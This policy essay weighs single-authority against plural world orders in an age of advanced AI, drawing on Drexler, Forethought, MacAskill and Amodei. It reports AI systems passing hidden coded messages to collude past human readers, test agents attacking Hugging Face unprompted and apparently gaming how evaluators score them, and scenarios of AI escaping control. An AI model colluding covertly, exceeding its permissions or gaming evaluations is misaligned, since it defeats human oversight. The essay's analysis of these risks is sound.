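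Checks among AI systems can also fail when the systems exchange hidden messages, which makes them less independent than they appear. Drexler would have competing models propose plans, people choose between them, and other systems carry out limited tasks while critics look for faults. He expects systems with opposed roles to find collusion difficult. But *Welcome New Players* reports an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which one AI had inside information about Microsoft that it was not allowed to disclose. It replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon, which meant nothing to human readers but which another AI correctly decoded as a warning about the shares.

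### Ramez Naam's appeal to history

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argues from the historical record. He contrasts two visions of a safe future with powerful AI. In the singleton version, the most trustworthy people happen to build superintelligence first and design it so well that everyone is safe. In the plural version, billions of people have access to many AI models, and safety comes from their ability to check and defend against one another.

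Naam expects accidents and misuse in the plural world, but he points out that the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone also brought both and still improved life overall. He argues that plural societies have been resilient and have done the most for their people's welfare and freedom, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century. Fear of runaway AI, by contrast, depends largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who would give up plurality.

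Stalin's terror and Mao's famine happened where nobody could overrule the ruler. They are strong evidence of the dangers of tyranny, and a good reason to distrust any plan that depends on the best people winning a race.

But most of Naam's evidence compares kinds of society, while the choice between world orders is about relations among societies. Liberal democracies did well in a world of many states, and so did some dictatorships. The First World War began among several powers, none of which could dominate the rest, and it killed millions of people although no single ruler had intended that. None of the technologies he lists was a weapon that a small group could use to kill everyone, so their record provides little evidence about a technology that is. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, the record would look just as reassuring until the first failure.

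The burden of proof is harder to assign than Naam suggests, because no one has tried either a singleton or giving billions of people a superintelligence.

### A lead that comes before the defences

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that nobody can be confident of winning an AI race. New algorithms can reduce the computing power a rival needs, so counting its chips may be misleading. Governments also do not know what others have stolen. In 2023 investigators discovered that a Chinese operation, Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. And no one has seen a war in which AI systems on both sides invent new weapons and countermeasures as they fight.

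Drexler hopes this uncertainty will push governments towards a settlement. If it cleared up, the danger might get worse, because a country that believed it was losing could strike while it still had the chance, perhaps by exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would wreck unprotected electronics, including data centres far inland, without directly harming people. In discussing artificial general intelligence, *Welcome New Players* similarly argues that a widespread belief that someone is about to take over the world could start a war even if the belief is false.

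The sharing argument has a related weakness, because the same calculation would justify gambling instead of restraint if one side gained an overwhelming and reliable lead. In the illustration above, a power whose wealth has logarithmic value should refuse to gamble at 90 per cent odds but accept at 99 per cent.

So the order in which capabilities arrive is crucial. Drexler expects software that programmers can prove secure to come first, because AI is already good at writing code and proving theorems. Structured transparency would come next, since it needs trustworthy software, and then greater manufacturing capacity. Verified defences on an overwhelming scale would come last because they need everything else. By his own forecast, then, a country could gain a decisive offensive advantage in cyberwarfare or autonomous weapons before anyone had built the defences meant to make it harmless.

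Drexler proposes preparing for a defensive settlement that rival governments could adopt later, without asking them to stop competing now. Analysts in these countries would draw up detailed plans, and informal talks would make the plans familiar. When the risks became alarming enough, leaders could quickly adopt the plans and carry them out with factories and AI systems that the arms race had already produced. He thinks the change might take years, or possibly months.

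If one side sees the need before the other, Drexler would have it apply pressure, preferably through what the strategist Thomas Schelling called warnings. A warning describes what will happen anyway, in this case a race that might destroy both countries, whereas a threat promises a punishment that the other side may not believe will come. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* suggests that states could also announce in advance which AI developments would cause them to intervene. Forethought proposes that the United States make credible commitments to share the benefits of advanced AI and respect other countries' sovereignty, so that those countries feel less need to race.

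These measures could help while the outcome is in doubt, but they have least influence over a clear leader, who most needs persuading. The sympathetic guide *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* notes that Drexler says little about the order of AI's effects, the concentration of economic power, and the ways a hypercapable world could go badly wrong. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann tries to describe a route between domination by one power and competition that wears away what people value, and states that it assumes gradual progress and several leading powers. Drexler's pivot needs much the same assumptions. If AI improves slowly enough for rivals to stay close, they may have time to build defences together, but if one of them pulls far ahead in a few months, the plans will probably go unused.

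### Encryption after the lattice results

An inspector who can examine an AI model closely may be able to copy it, a problem that did not arise with missile silos. *Welcome New Players* suggests using homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. In an example from the researcher Andrew Trask, Alice encrypts her AI model and sends it to Bob, who trains it on his data without being able to read the model. Alice then decrypts the trained model, encrypts it with a different key, and sends it to Carol. Regulators might use related methods to test a model without learning how it works. According to the chapter, however, large-scale use would be prohibitively expensive for now.

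Most practical homomorphic encryption hides information in lattices, high-dimensional grids that are very hard to navigate without a secret key. It usually relies on "structured" lattices, whose regular patterns make computation faster. In November 2026 Anthropic released a new attack on some structured-lattice problems, including versions of Ring-LWE, the basis of many homomorphic schemes.

The attack is not practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November. The assessment found that against the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. The attack would also need a large quantum computer. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography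 results* (2026) likewise concludes that the attack does not break lattice cryptography.

CIRG's assessment does not cover homomorphic encryption, but its technical notes give some reason for concern. The new attack improves relative to older ones as *n*, the size of each structured component, increases. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security. Homomorphic schemes often use a single component with an *n* in the thousands or tens of thousands, partly to leave room for the noise that each computation adds. They are therefore closer to the conditions in which the attack improves most.

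For a fixed number of components, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* to the power of a multiple of log *n*. If the multiple were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the attack would take 2²²⁵ steps when *n* is 32,768 and 2²⁵⁶ steps when *n* is doubled. If the running time grew exponentially with *n* instead, the same doubling would raise the exponent from 225 to 450. Designers who counted on a larger *n* for long-term security would therefore gain much less than they expected. The true constants may be enormous, so these figures do not estimate the work needed to break any real system.

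Other findings in the same release strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which cryptographers can also use to build homomorphic encryption. That version would be slower, a serious drawback for a method that already needs too much computation. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer, though they run only slightly faster than exponential time. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic still considers the two standards among the strongest available but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

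A lasting arms treaty needs encryption that stays secure for decades. A rival could store encrypted inspection data today and decrypt it in twenty years, when the weapons it describes might still be in service. Governments might reasonably refuse to put their most sensitive information into a system that depends on one mathematical assumption. CIRG recommends combining cryptographic schemes that rest on different assumptions and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken part quickly. The same advice would be sensible for arms inspectors.

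AI is also making it harder to know which ciphers are safe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses, unrelated to the lattice results, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

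That may have been the responsible course, but it would worry a foreign government relying on encryption to keep its secrets during an inspection. The country with the best AI might be able to read the other side's data while both sides officially believed it was secure. If every cipher failed, aircraft, cameras and visiting inspectors could still count missile silos, but they could not find out what an AI model inside a data centre was able to do.

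## Whether a diverse future would be a better one, 2025 to 2026

Even if inspectors could verify every agreement and no society ever attacked another, people would still need a reason to prefer many independent societies to a single well-run one. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series on which Fin Moorhouse collaborated, examines how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives.

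In an example close to his own estimates, MacAskill assumes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10 per cent as good as the best it could achieve. Making survival certain would add 2 per cent of the best future's value (20 per cent of 10). Making the future as good as possible, without changing the odds of survival, would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90). On these figures, a slightly less safe world order could be the better choice if it led to a much better future.

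### Why a very good future may be a narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They think this world might still achieve only a small fraction of what is possible, because it could contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants do not notice. For most of history, people lived with slavery and the subjugation of women, often without seeing them as wrong.

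The flaw might be that people can own digital minds and switch them off at will. People might also misunderstand wellbeing, and fill the world with bliss when knowledge and friendship also matter, or pursue achievement when only pleasure matters. Or a society might stay in one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy with good lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many such factors. If there are five factors and a society scores 70 per cent on each, the average is 70 per cent but the product is about 17 per cent.

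MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value by asking which gambles would be worth hoping for. If common-sense utopia is only 10 per cent as good as the best future, then an 11 per cent chance of the best future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction would be better than common-sense utopia for certain. Few people would agree with that, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. Anyone who would reject every such gamble believes, in effect, that common-sense utopia is already close to the best, so a search for better values has little to add. They reply that such easygoing views are surprisingly hard to state precisely. For example, someone might think that extra happiness eventually stops mattering but extra suffering never does. A small proportion of misery could then spoil a large civilization.

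A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that the joy and freedom in a future that scores low on this scale would be real and might far exceed anything people have today.

### Whether people would come to agree

If everyone eventually found the right values and acted on them, a world with one ruler would turn out as well as a world with many. A surprising number of people who read drafts of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of finding those values and acting on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree. By "right" they mean objectively correct, though readers who doubt that morality is objective can substitute the values they would hold after ideal reflection.

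People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are important, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of desires will want to build very different lives. Some present agreement also results from pressure. In 1890, while the American government was pressing the Mormon Church to abandon polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close now and still end up very far apart after much more of it.

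Liberal values may have spread over the past few centuries because they suited industrial economies, or because liberal countries won the major wars, so their spread might not show that societies converge. Much moral progress also happened because oppressed people campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't campaign, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not campaign either if their makers designed them never to complain.

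Advanced AI could give everyone excellent moral advice, but people might not want it. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not act on them, and a dictator who feared that the truth would change his goals could refuse to learn it. If there are no such truths, people who start from different intuitions have no single set of views to converge on. Even two committed utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind can have them.

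Greater wealth might make people more generous, since there is only so much they can usefully spend on themselves, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn $800 billion a year from their fortunes, and that they give away about $50 billion of that, or 6 per cent.

These are good reasons not to rely on a dictator's moral improvement, but weaker reasons to expect disaster from every remaining disagreement. Small differences are that harmful only if the target is as narrow as the two authors believe. Their pessimism also applies to a plural world. If most people never find the right values, most independent societies won't either, so plurality will help only if the few that do can get more than their small share of the world would suggest.

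### How moral trade could satisfy several values

Moral trade might benefit parties with different values. Each gives up something that matters less to them in return for something that matters more. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, and both will think the world has improved.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to space. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and care little about anywhere else, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also share the same resources. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

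Trade achieves much less when every group always wants more and has its own exact idea of the best use of resources. Two groups that worship different gods, for example, want to use the same places for incompatible purposes, so they may gain less by trading with each other than either would by trading with environmentalists. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, shows that if two groups control a galaxy each, even an ideal compromise that satisfies both almost completely in both galaxies only doubles what each could have achieved alone.

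Davidson and his co-authors see more potential in things that everybody values a little. In their example, a million people own a galaxy each. Each person values filling their own galaxy with simulations of themselves at 1,000 points, and any galaxy of flourishing strangers at 1 point. A person acting alone chooses the simulations and gets 1,000 points, but if all million people choose the strangers, each gets a million points.

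But anyone who breaks the agreement while the others keep it gets 1,000 points from simulations and 999,999 from everybody else's galaxies, 999 more than they would get by cooperating. Everyone has the same incentive, so the agreement may collapse. Davidson and his co-authors had hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts work, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. Governments have usually solved it by taxing people. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend distributing power widely but avoiding "highly fragmented governance", such as a world of millions of independent states that nobody can compel to contribute.

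This is awkward for pluralists, because it suggests that people with diverse values would do best under a common authority with the power to tax. But a majority that controls such an authority could ban things that only a minority values, which MacAskill and Moorhouse list among the obstacles to a good future. The safest option may be an authority that can collect money for widely shared goals but cannot forbid harmless minority projects. It would also matter which goals people shared, because everyone could agree to fill the universe with something worthless.

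### Why threats can make trade worse than nothing

Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob pays her, rather than offer him something he wants. She may do it if he refuses, and if he pays, he loses resources he could have used for good. Either way, Bob may reasonably wish Alice had never existed.

Distance would not protect Bob from Alice's threats. Earlier arguments for separate settlements assumed that a society would be safe from its neighbours if their weapons could not reach it. But Alice can threaten Bob just by sending a message, because he cares about what happens on her side of the border. Refusing all messages would protect him from threats but also stop him from trading.

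Threats that people carry out are especially harmful if bad things count for more than good things. In a note to *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If a given amount of resources can produce equal quantities of either, then at a weight of ten, using one-eleventh of all resources to carry out threats would cancel the value of everything else. At a weight of four, it would take one-fifth.

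A law against threats would need an enforcer, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would accept such a law or that it would last. It would also be hard to write. A critic of *The Elysium Proposal*, a plan for AI to give people separate utopias, imagines rules that forbid people to torture the minds they create and require every new mind to be glad to exist. An AI that wanted to hurt someone could still design a mind that met both conditions but suffered in a way that person in particular would find horrific. The enforcer could ban that too, but it would then be judging why people create minds, which goes far beyond enforcing a few minimal rules.

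### One ruler or ten

Suppose, for illustration, that any given ruler has a 10 per cent chance of having good values. If one person rules the world, the chance that the world has a ruler with good values is 10 per cent. If there are ten independent rulers, the chance that at least one has good values is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

On average, though, people with good values hold 10 per cent of the power in both cases, so if the value of the future is proportional to their share, dividing the world into ten gains nothing. The benefit comes from trade. If a single good ruler among the ten could bargain for 80 per cent of the value of the best possible future, the average result would be at least 52 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under one ruler. But if a good future required all ten rulers to have good values, its chance would fall to one in ten billion.

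The 65 per cent figure also assumes that the rulers' values are unrelated. If they all came from the same company or party and thought alike, they would count as one ruler, and the chance would fall to 10 per cent. If they split into two blocs whose members thought alike, it would be 19 per cent, and with five such blocs it would be 41 per cent. Ten governments that took all their moral advice from copies of one AI model might lose much of their independence in the same way.

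The same arithmetic applies to cruelty. If each ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being cruel, going from one ruler to ten raises the chance that at least one is cruel from 10 to 65 per cent. But the chance that everyone lives under cruelty falls from 10 per cent to almost zero. If the ten societies are the same size, the expected number of victims is the same as under a single ruler.

A good ruler may also have to deal with a cruel one. If nobody can be both, there is a 41 per cent chance that the ten include at least one of each, and only a 24 per cent chance that they include a good ruler and no cruel one. Even if a cruel ruler's threats destroyed everything a good ruler could achieve, 24 per cent would still be better than the 10 per cent chance that a single ruler would be good. But ten rulers might still be worse than one if the threats led to large-scale torture, since some worlds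 are worse than one with no people.

### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) gives a more detailed model of how far power should be spread. In it, people who hold power after rapid progress in AI bid for resources in space. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings of many kinds. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as empty space or copies of themselves. Most people are "easygoers", who care about the Milky Way and nearby galaxies but not about distant ones, so the bodhisattvas and rivals can buy the distant galaxies cheaply.

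The value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share of these distant resources, *B*/(*B* + *R*), where *B* and *R* are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. If a fraction *p* of people are bodhisattvas and *q* are rivals, then the average result with *N* powerholders is

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that anyone wants the distant galaxies. Adding powerholders raises that chance toward 100%, but does not change the average split between bodhisattvas and rivals.

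The model can also include "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the value of everything to zero, perhaps by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. The table uses Forethought's example of one bodhisattva and one rival in every 10,000 people. The last column adds one destroyer in every 100,000 people, which is within the range Forethought considers plausible.

| Powerholders | Average value without destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
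|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

Adding a powerholder can do little harm when there are few, because there is probably no bodhisattva yet whose work a destroyer could ruin. Once there are many, one of them is probably a bodhisattva, so adding more mainly raises the risk of a destroyer. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage, because others would see the danger and demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system.

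Diversity could also improve people's thinking. A dictator may hear only from flatterers, and Forethought expects that having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one would provide most of the benefit of disagreement among equals. A larger group is more likely to include someone who defends a rare but important value, or who asks AI systems to build the best case for every known moral view. Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen make a similar point about ordinary life in a draft paper discussed in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026). They argue that society benefits when some people care most about curing cancer, others care most about protesting against unjust governments, and a few explore unusual moral ideas, most of which will turn out to be wrong.

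Overall, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. The range depends heavily on guesses, such as how common bodhisattvas are, which Forethought puts at between one person in four and one in a million. At one in four, a committee of ten would have a 94 per cent chance of including one, but at one in a million, even a million people would have only a 63 per cent chance. People who seize power together are also likely to be much more alike than a random sample, and people who seek power may have worse values than average. The model also leaves out fairness, and Forethought thinks a fuller account would favour spreading power more widely.

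The model is a much better argument against a coup by a small group than for a world of independent states, because its result depends on the number of powerholders, not the number of countries. A democratic world government could have billions of powerholders, while ten sovereign dictatorships would have ten. Independence matters more if the world government decides everything by majority vote. A value held by one person in 10,000 would then have no influence, whereas in the model that person owns resources and can trade them. Federal guarantees or strong property rights could protect such minority values without full independence, as long as the central authority respected them.

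Some philosophers think variety makes the world better in itself, a view Eric Schwitzgebel defends in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*. MacAskill told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2026 that he had been developing a theory on which diversity has intrinsic value, partly to avoid the conclusion that an ideal universe would be a monoculture. If they are right, a world full of copies of the best possible life would lack something valuable. But a single authority might also be able to protect variety.

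### Viatopia as a place to decide from

Society could aim for viatopia, MacAskill's intermediate state, instead of choosing a final goal before anyone knows what the best future is. The name means "by way of this place". In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who does not know what to do in life but can see that a good education would keep options open.

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and the ability to benefit from trade as the equivalent for whole societies. He also wants people to have the means and motivation to reflect on their values, and wants public deliberation to let better arguments win over time. He and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a "long reflection", a safe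 and stable period in which humanity would debate what makes a good life. MacAskill now treats this as one possible version of viatopia.

Keeping options open would restrict people who have already made up their minds. A religious community sure of its faith might want to settle a thousand star systems at once and bind its descendants to that faith forever. Viatopia would have to stop it, or at least persuade it to wait, because its decision would close off possibilities for everyone else. Some agreement or authority would therefore have to cover all the independent societies, even if it left their internal affairs alone. MacAskill has not yet explained who would decide when the wait should end.

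In November 2026 Stefan Torges of Forethought argued in *How long is the long reflection?* that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". If people need generations of experience, and not just better arguments, to change their values, the temporary arrangements would have to last for generations without becoming permanent.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilization 5 per cent worse at every later time. The expected value of the future, compared with a future that has neither problem, is 99 per cent without the government and 95 per cent with it, so the government is the worse option.

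These numbers are illustrative, and different numbers would reverse the result. The world government would be worth having if it removed a risk of more than 5 per cent, and Bostrom fears dangers much greater than that. It would also be worth having if the 5 per cent loss lasted only a century or two, because civilization might survive for billions of years. The case against the world government therefore depends more on whether anyone could later dissolve it than on how much variety it would suppress.

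### Progress as a patchwork quilt

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), the AI researcher Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that humanity is on its way to a best future. They treat deep disagreement as lasting, and do not assume that rational people would end up agreeing if they had enough time and information. In their view, practical inventions such as conventions, norms and institutions hold a diverse society together by letting people cooperate without sharing the same values.

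On this account, progress is like sewing new patches onto a quilt that never has to match a finished design. AI developers should then ask how people can live together instead of looking for a single set of human values to put into machines. An AI system would have to learn what is appropriate in each place, and different communities could expect different things of it. When people follow shared norms, they spend less energy on conflict and more on new ideas.

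MacAskill also doubts that people will converge, but he thinks a future can fall far short of the best even if everyone in it is content. Leibo and colleagues' approach is much easier to use because it doesn't require knowing what the best future is. Nobody can tell whether civilization has achieved 10 or 60 per cent of its potential, whereas a diplomat can see whether two countries have stopped fighting. But Leibo and colleagues have less to say about a peaceful society that is getting something badly wrong.

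They anticipate the charge of relativism, replying that a quilt can have any pattern but falls apart if the stitching is poor, and that researchers can rigorously study which methods of learning and resolving conflict work. Their central aim is to keep conflicts from getting out of control and tearing communities apart.

That answers the objection that the quilt has no standards, but not objections to what happens inside a particular community. A community can be stable because its victims are too weak to cause trouble. Chickens do not rebel, and neither would digital servants designed to be obedient. If social arrangements are judged mainly by whether they keep the peace, harm to the most helpless victims will count least.

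### Abuse inside independent societies

Political theorists have argued for decades about how a tolerant state should treat intolerant communities inside it. Chandran Kukathas, whose preference for anarchy came up in the debate over Nozick, thinks outsiders should leave such communities alone as long as their members can leave. He treats toleration as a basic principle because it respects people's consciences and keeps the peace. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), a review of his book, contrasts him with Will Kymlicka, who values cultures because they give individuals a setting in which to make choices. Kymlicka would therefore not tolerate a community that restricted its members' religious freedom or refused to educate girls.

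The right to leave does not settle this dispute because, as in Nozick's framework, children may be unable to use it and animals cannot. Kymlicka has the better case, since someone has to protect people before they are able to choose, even if the protector then has to judge how other societies live.

Some of those judgements are harder than others. Susan Moller Okin argued that deeply sexist cultures should not qualify for special group rights. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, agrees that respect for a culture can never excuse oppression and condemns forced marriage and the genital cutting of children. But he thinks she concentrates on extreme cases and neglects the difficulty of judging other cultures. He points out that in some societies adult women, including academics, freely choose genital cutting after the birth of their last child. A global ban on torturing children would be easy to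 defend, but it would leave open how to respond to those women's choice.

Independence makes abuse harder to stop from outside, and a world with thousands of sovereign societies would probably contain some terrible ones. A world authority could rescue their victims, but only if it recognized the abuse. If the governments of 2026 had merged into a single democracy, it would almost certainly have allowed factory farming everywhere, because most of its voters would have eaten the products. In a plural world, a few countries can ban a practice that most others still accept, and show them that they can manage without it.

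The history of slavery supports both sides. Britain could abolish the slave trade without waiting for the rest of the world to agree. But as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, many other countries gave up slavery partly under British pressure, so enslaved people there benefited from Britain not fully respecting those countries' independence.

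## Who would impose a unified order in the age of advanced AI, 2024 to 2026

Britain used its power against slavery abroad, but also for worse causes. In 1839 it went to war with China after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. A practical objection to a unified world order is that a country strong enough to overrule others can do so for any purpose.

According to this objection, a unified order comes about when some government, group or machine is strong enough to impose it, and whoever imposes it decides what it will be like. Even if a tolerant and accountable world authority would be better than any plural world, people who try to create one may end up helping somebody else build a tyranny. The fair comparison is between a plural world and the orders that the most likely winners would impose, weighted by each winner's chances.

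Advanced AI strengthens the objection because a world government might come about without anyone founding it. As Forethought points out, a company or country that builds superintelligence has to decide whom the system obeys. It can write a constitution for the system, but the most obvious arrangement lets the project's governing board make the final decision whenever the constitution is unclear or needs changing. If the system's labour quickly made up more than 99 per cent of the economy, the board could decide the future of the whole world, including whether to share its power.

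### Three possible rulers

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize power. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI for surveillance. He puts democracies with advanced AI second, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres and could seize them, and then AI companies.

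Amodei thinks that if a hostile state's armed forces had powerful AI and other countries did not, those countries would be as helpless as mice at war with humans. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect them. AI might find ways to track missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. It might also subdue a country through surveillance and propaganda, leaving no obvious moment to retaliate.

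These are possibilities, and Amodei admits that the nuclear deterrent may still work. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals and allies. That is a fair challenge to the view that a few months' lead is decisive. It is a weaker challenge to the case Amodei fears most, in which the lead keeps growing because each generation of AI helps to design the next.

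The second possible ruler is a democracy's own government, if nobody can check it. Like Drexler, Amodei worries that machines could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse an illegal order. He would therefore rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he suggests that branches of government outside the executive might oversee autonomous weapons. An article in Current Affairs, an American political magazine, objects that he explains how terrible this power is and then helps supply it to the American military. He replies, in effect, that democracies cannot otherwise defend themselves. Even if he is right, the limits he proposes depend on the governments they are meant to restrain.

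The third candidate is a company, or an AI system that its makers no longer control. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and armed forces, but they have the best models and the most expertise in using them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluators were scoring them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can cooperate in ways their makers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that they would try to govern anyone.

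### A lead for the democracies

Amodei's best-known plan is the "entente strategy" from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build powerful systems quickly, and delay its rivals by denying them advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

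The coalition's governments would be in charge, above all the American government, because American companies build the strongest models. Like Drexler's leading force, these governments would answer only to their own voters. Allies would have some influence at first, since Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential or nearly essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought suggests that these allies should strengthen their position to keep all the power from ending up in one country. But it expects them to have bargaining power mainly in the early stages, and a country with superintelligence might eventually learn to do without them.

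Chinese leaders would have trouble accepting the coalition's offer. Amodei wants democracies to provide AI services that dictators cannot block, and he hopes dissidents will use them to undermine repressive governments. He has also described, without fully endorsing it, the view that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Leaders who believed him would expect to lose power if they accepted the offer. They might prefer to keep competing, or to strike before the coalition's lead became decisive.

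The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American national security interests, whatever anyone's ethical or political preferences. One reason to think so, which Bauschard gives, is that an AI powerful enough to make industry and alliances irrelevant might also be too powerful for the United States to control. In that case, the coalition could win the race without gaining the power to rule.

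### A project that several countries share

Several countries could instead build superintelligence together. Forethought prefers this to an unchecked project run by one country or company, even if only the United States and a few allies take part. Its reason is that a democracy could turn autocratic once its economy and army no longer need people. It considers a project with China extremely infeasible in the current political climate. But old enemies have become partners before, as Britain and France did in the early 1900s and Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s.

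The project's governing board would hold power. Its members could check one another as long as none of them could run the system alone, but it is harder to see how anyone could remove the whole board. Forethought recommends making such arrangements explicitly temporary. Its model is Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's founders started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Thomas Jefferson went further and argued that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years.

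Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for getting countries to join but a poor one for getting a powerful body to step down. A board that controlled a superintelligence would have the means to ignore a deadline, which communications satellites never gave their owners. The founders could train the system to stop obeying the board on a set date unless the member countries renewed the board's mandate, but everyone's freedom would then depend on that training having worked.

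Forethought also considers a deal in which China lets the United States build superintelligence alone. In return, the United States would promise to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. Both sides could gain, for the same reason Drexler expects sharing to work out better than fighting. Inspectors could check that China had stopped by tracking its chips and researchers. But no inspector could guarantee that the United States would keep its promises once it had a superintelligence and China did not.

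### A treaty to slow or stop development

A treaty that slowed or stopped AI development would leave power with existing governments, and any country that came to dislike the terms could withdraw. This makes a treaty the least threatening of these routes but also the easiest to undo. It would achieve little if it exempted military research, because the most dangerous projects could then continue in secret.

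Forethought sees some reasons for optimism. An economy that doubled every six months would be highly destabilizing, and leaders who are already powerful have little reason to risk a new world order. Each side would also have spies. The United States and China could therefore agree to limit how many power stations they build each year, and each could expect the other to comply because either could retaliate against cheating. This might work for things inspectors can count. But better algorithms need no new power stations, and the threat of retaliation is useless if one successful deception gives the cheater a permanent advantage.

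Amodei, who in 2024 wanted the democracies to scale up quickly, now wants them to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, are the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

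Amodei still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he would keep the export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. His plan is a slower version of the entente, since a coalition can safely slow down only while it stays ahead or its rivals slow down too.

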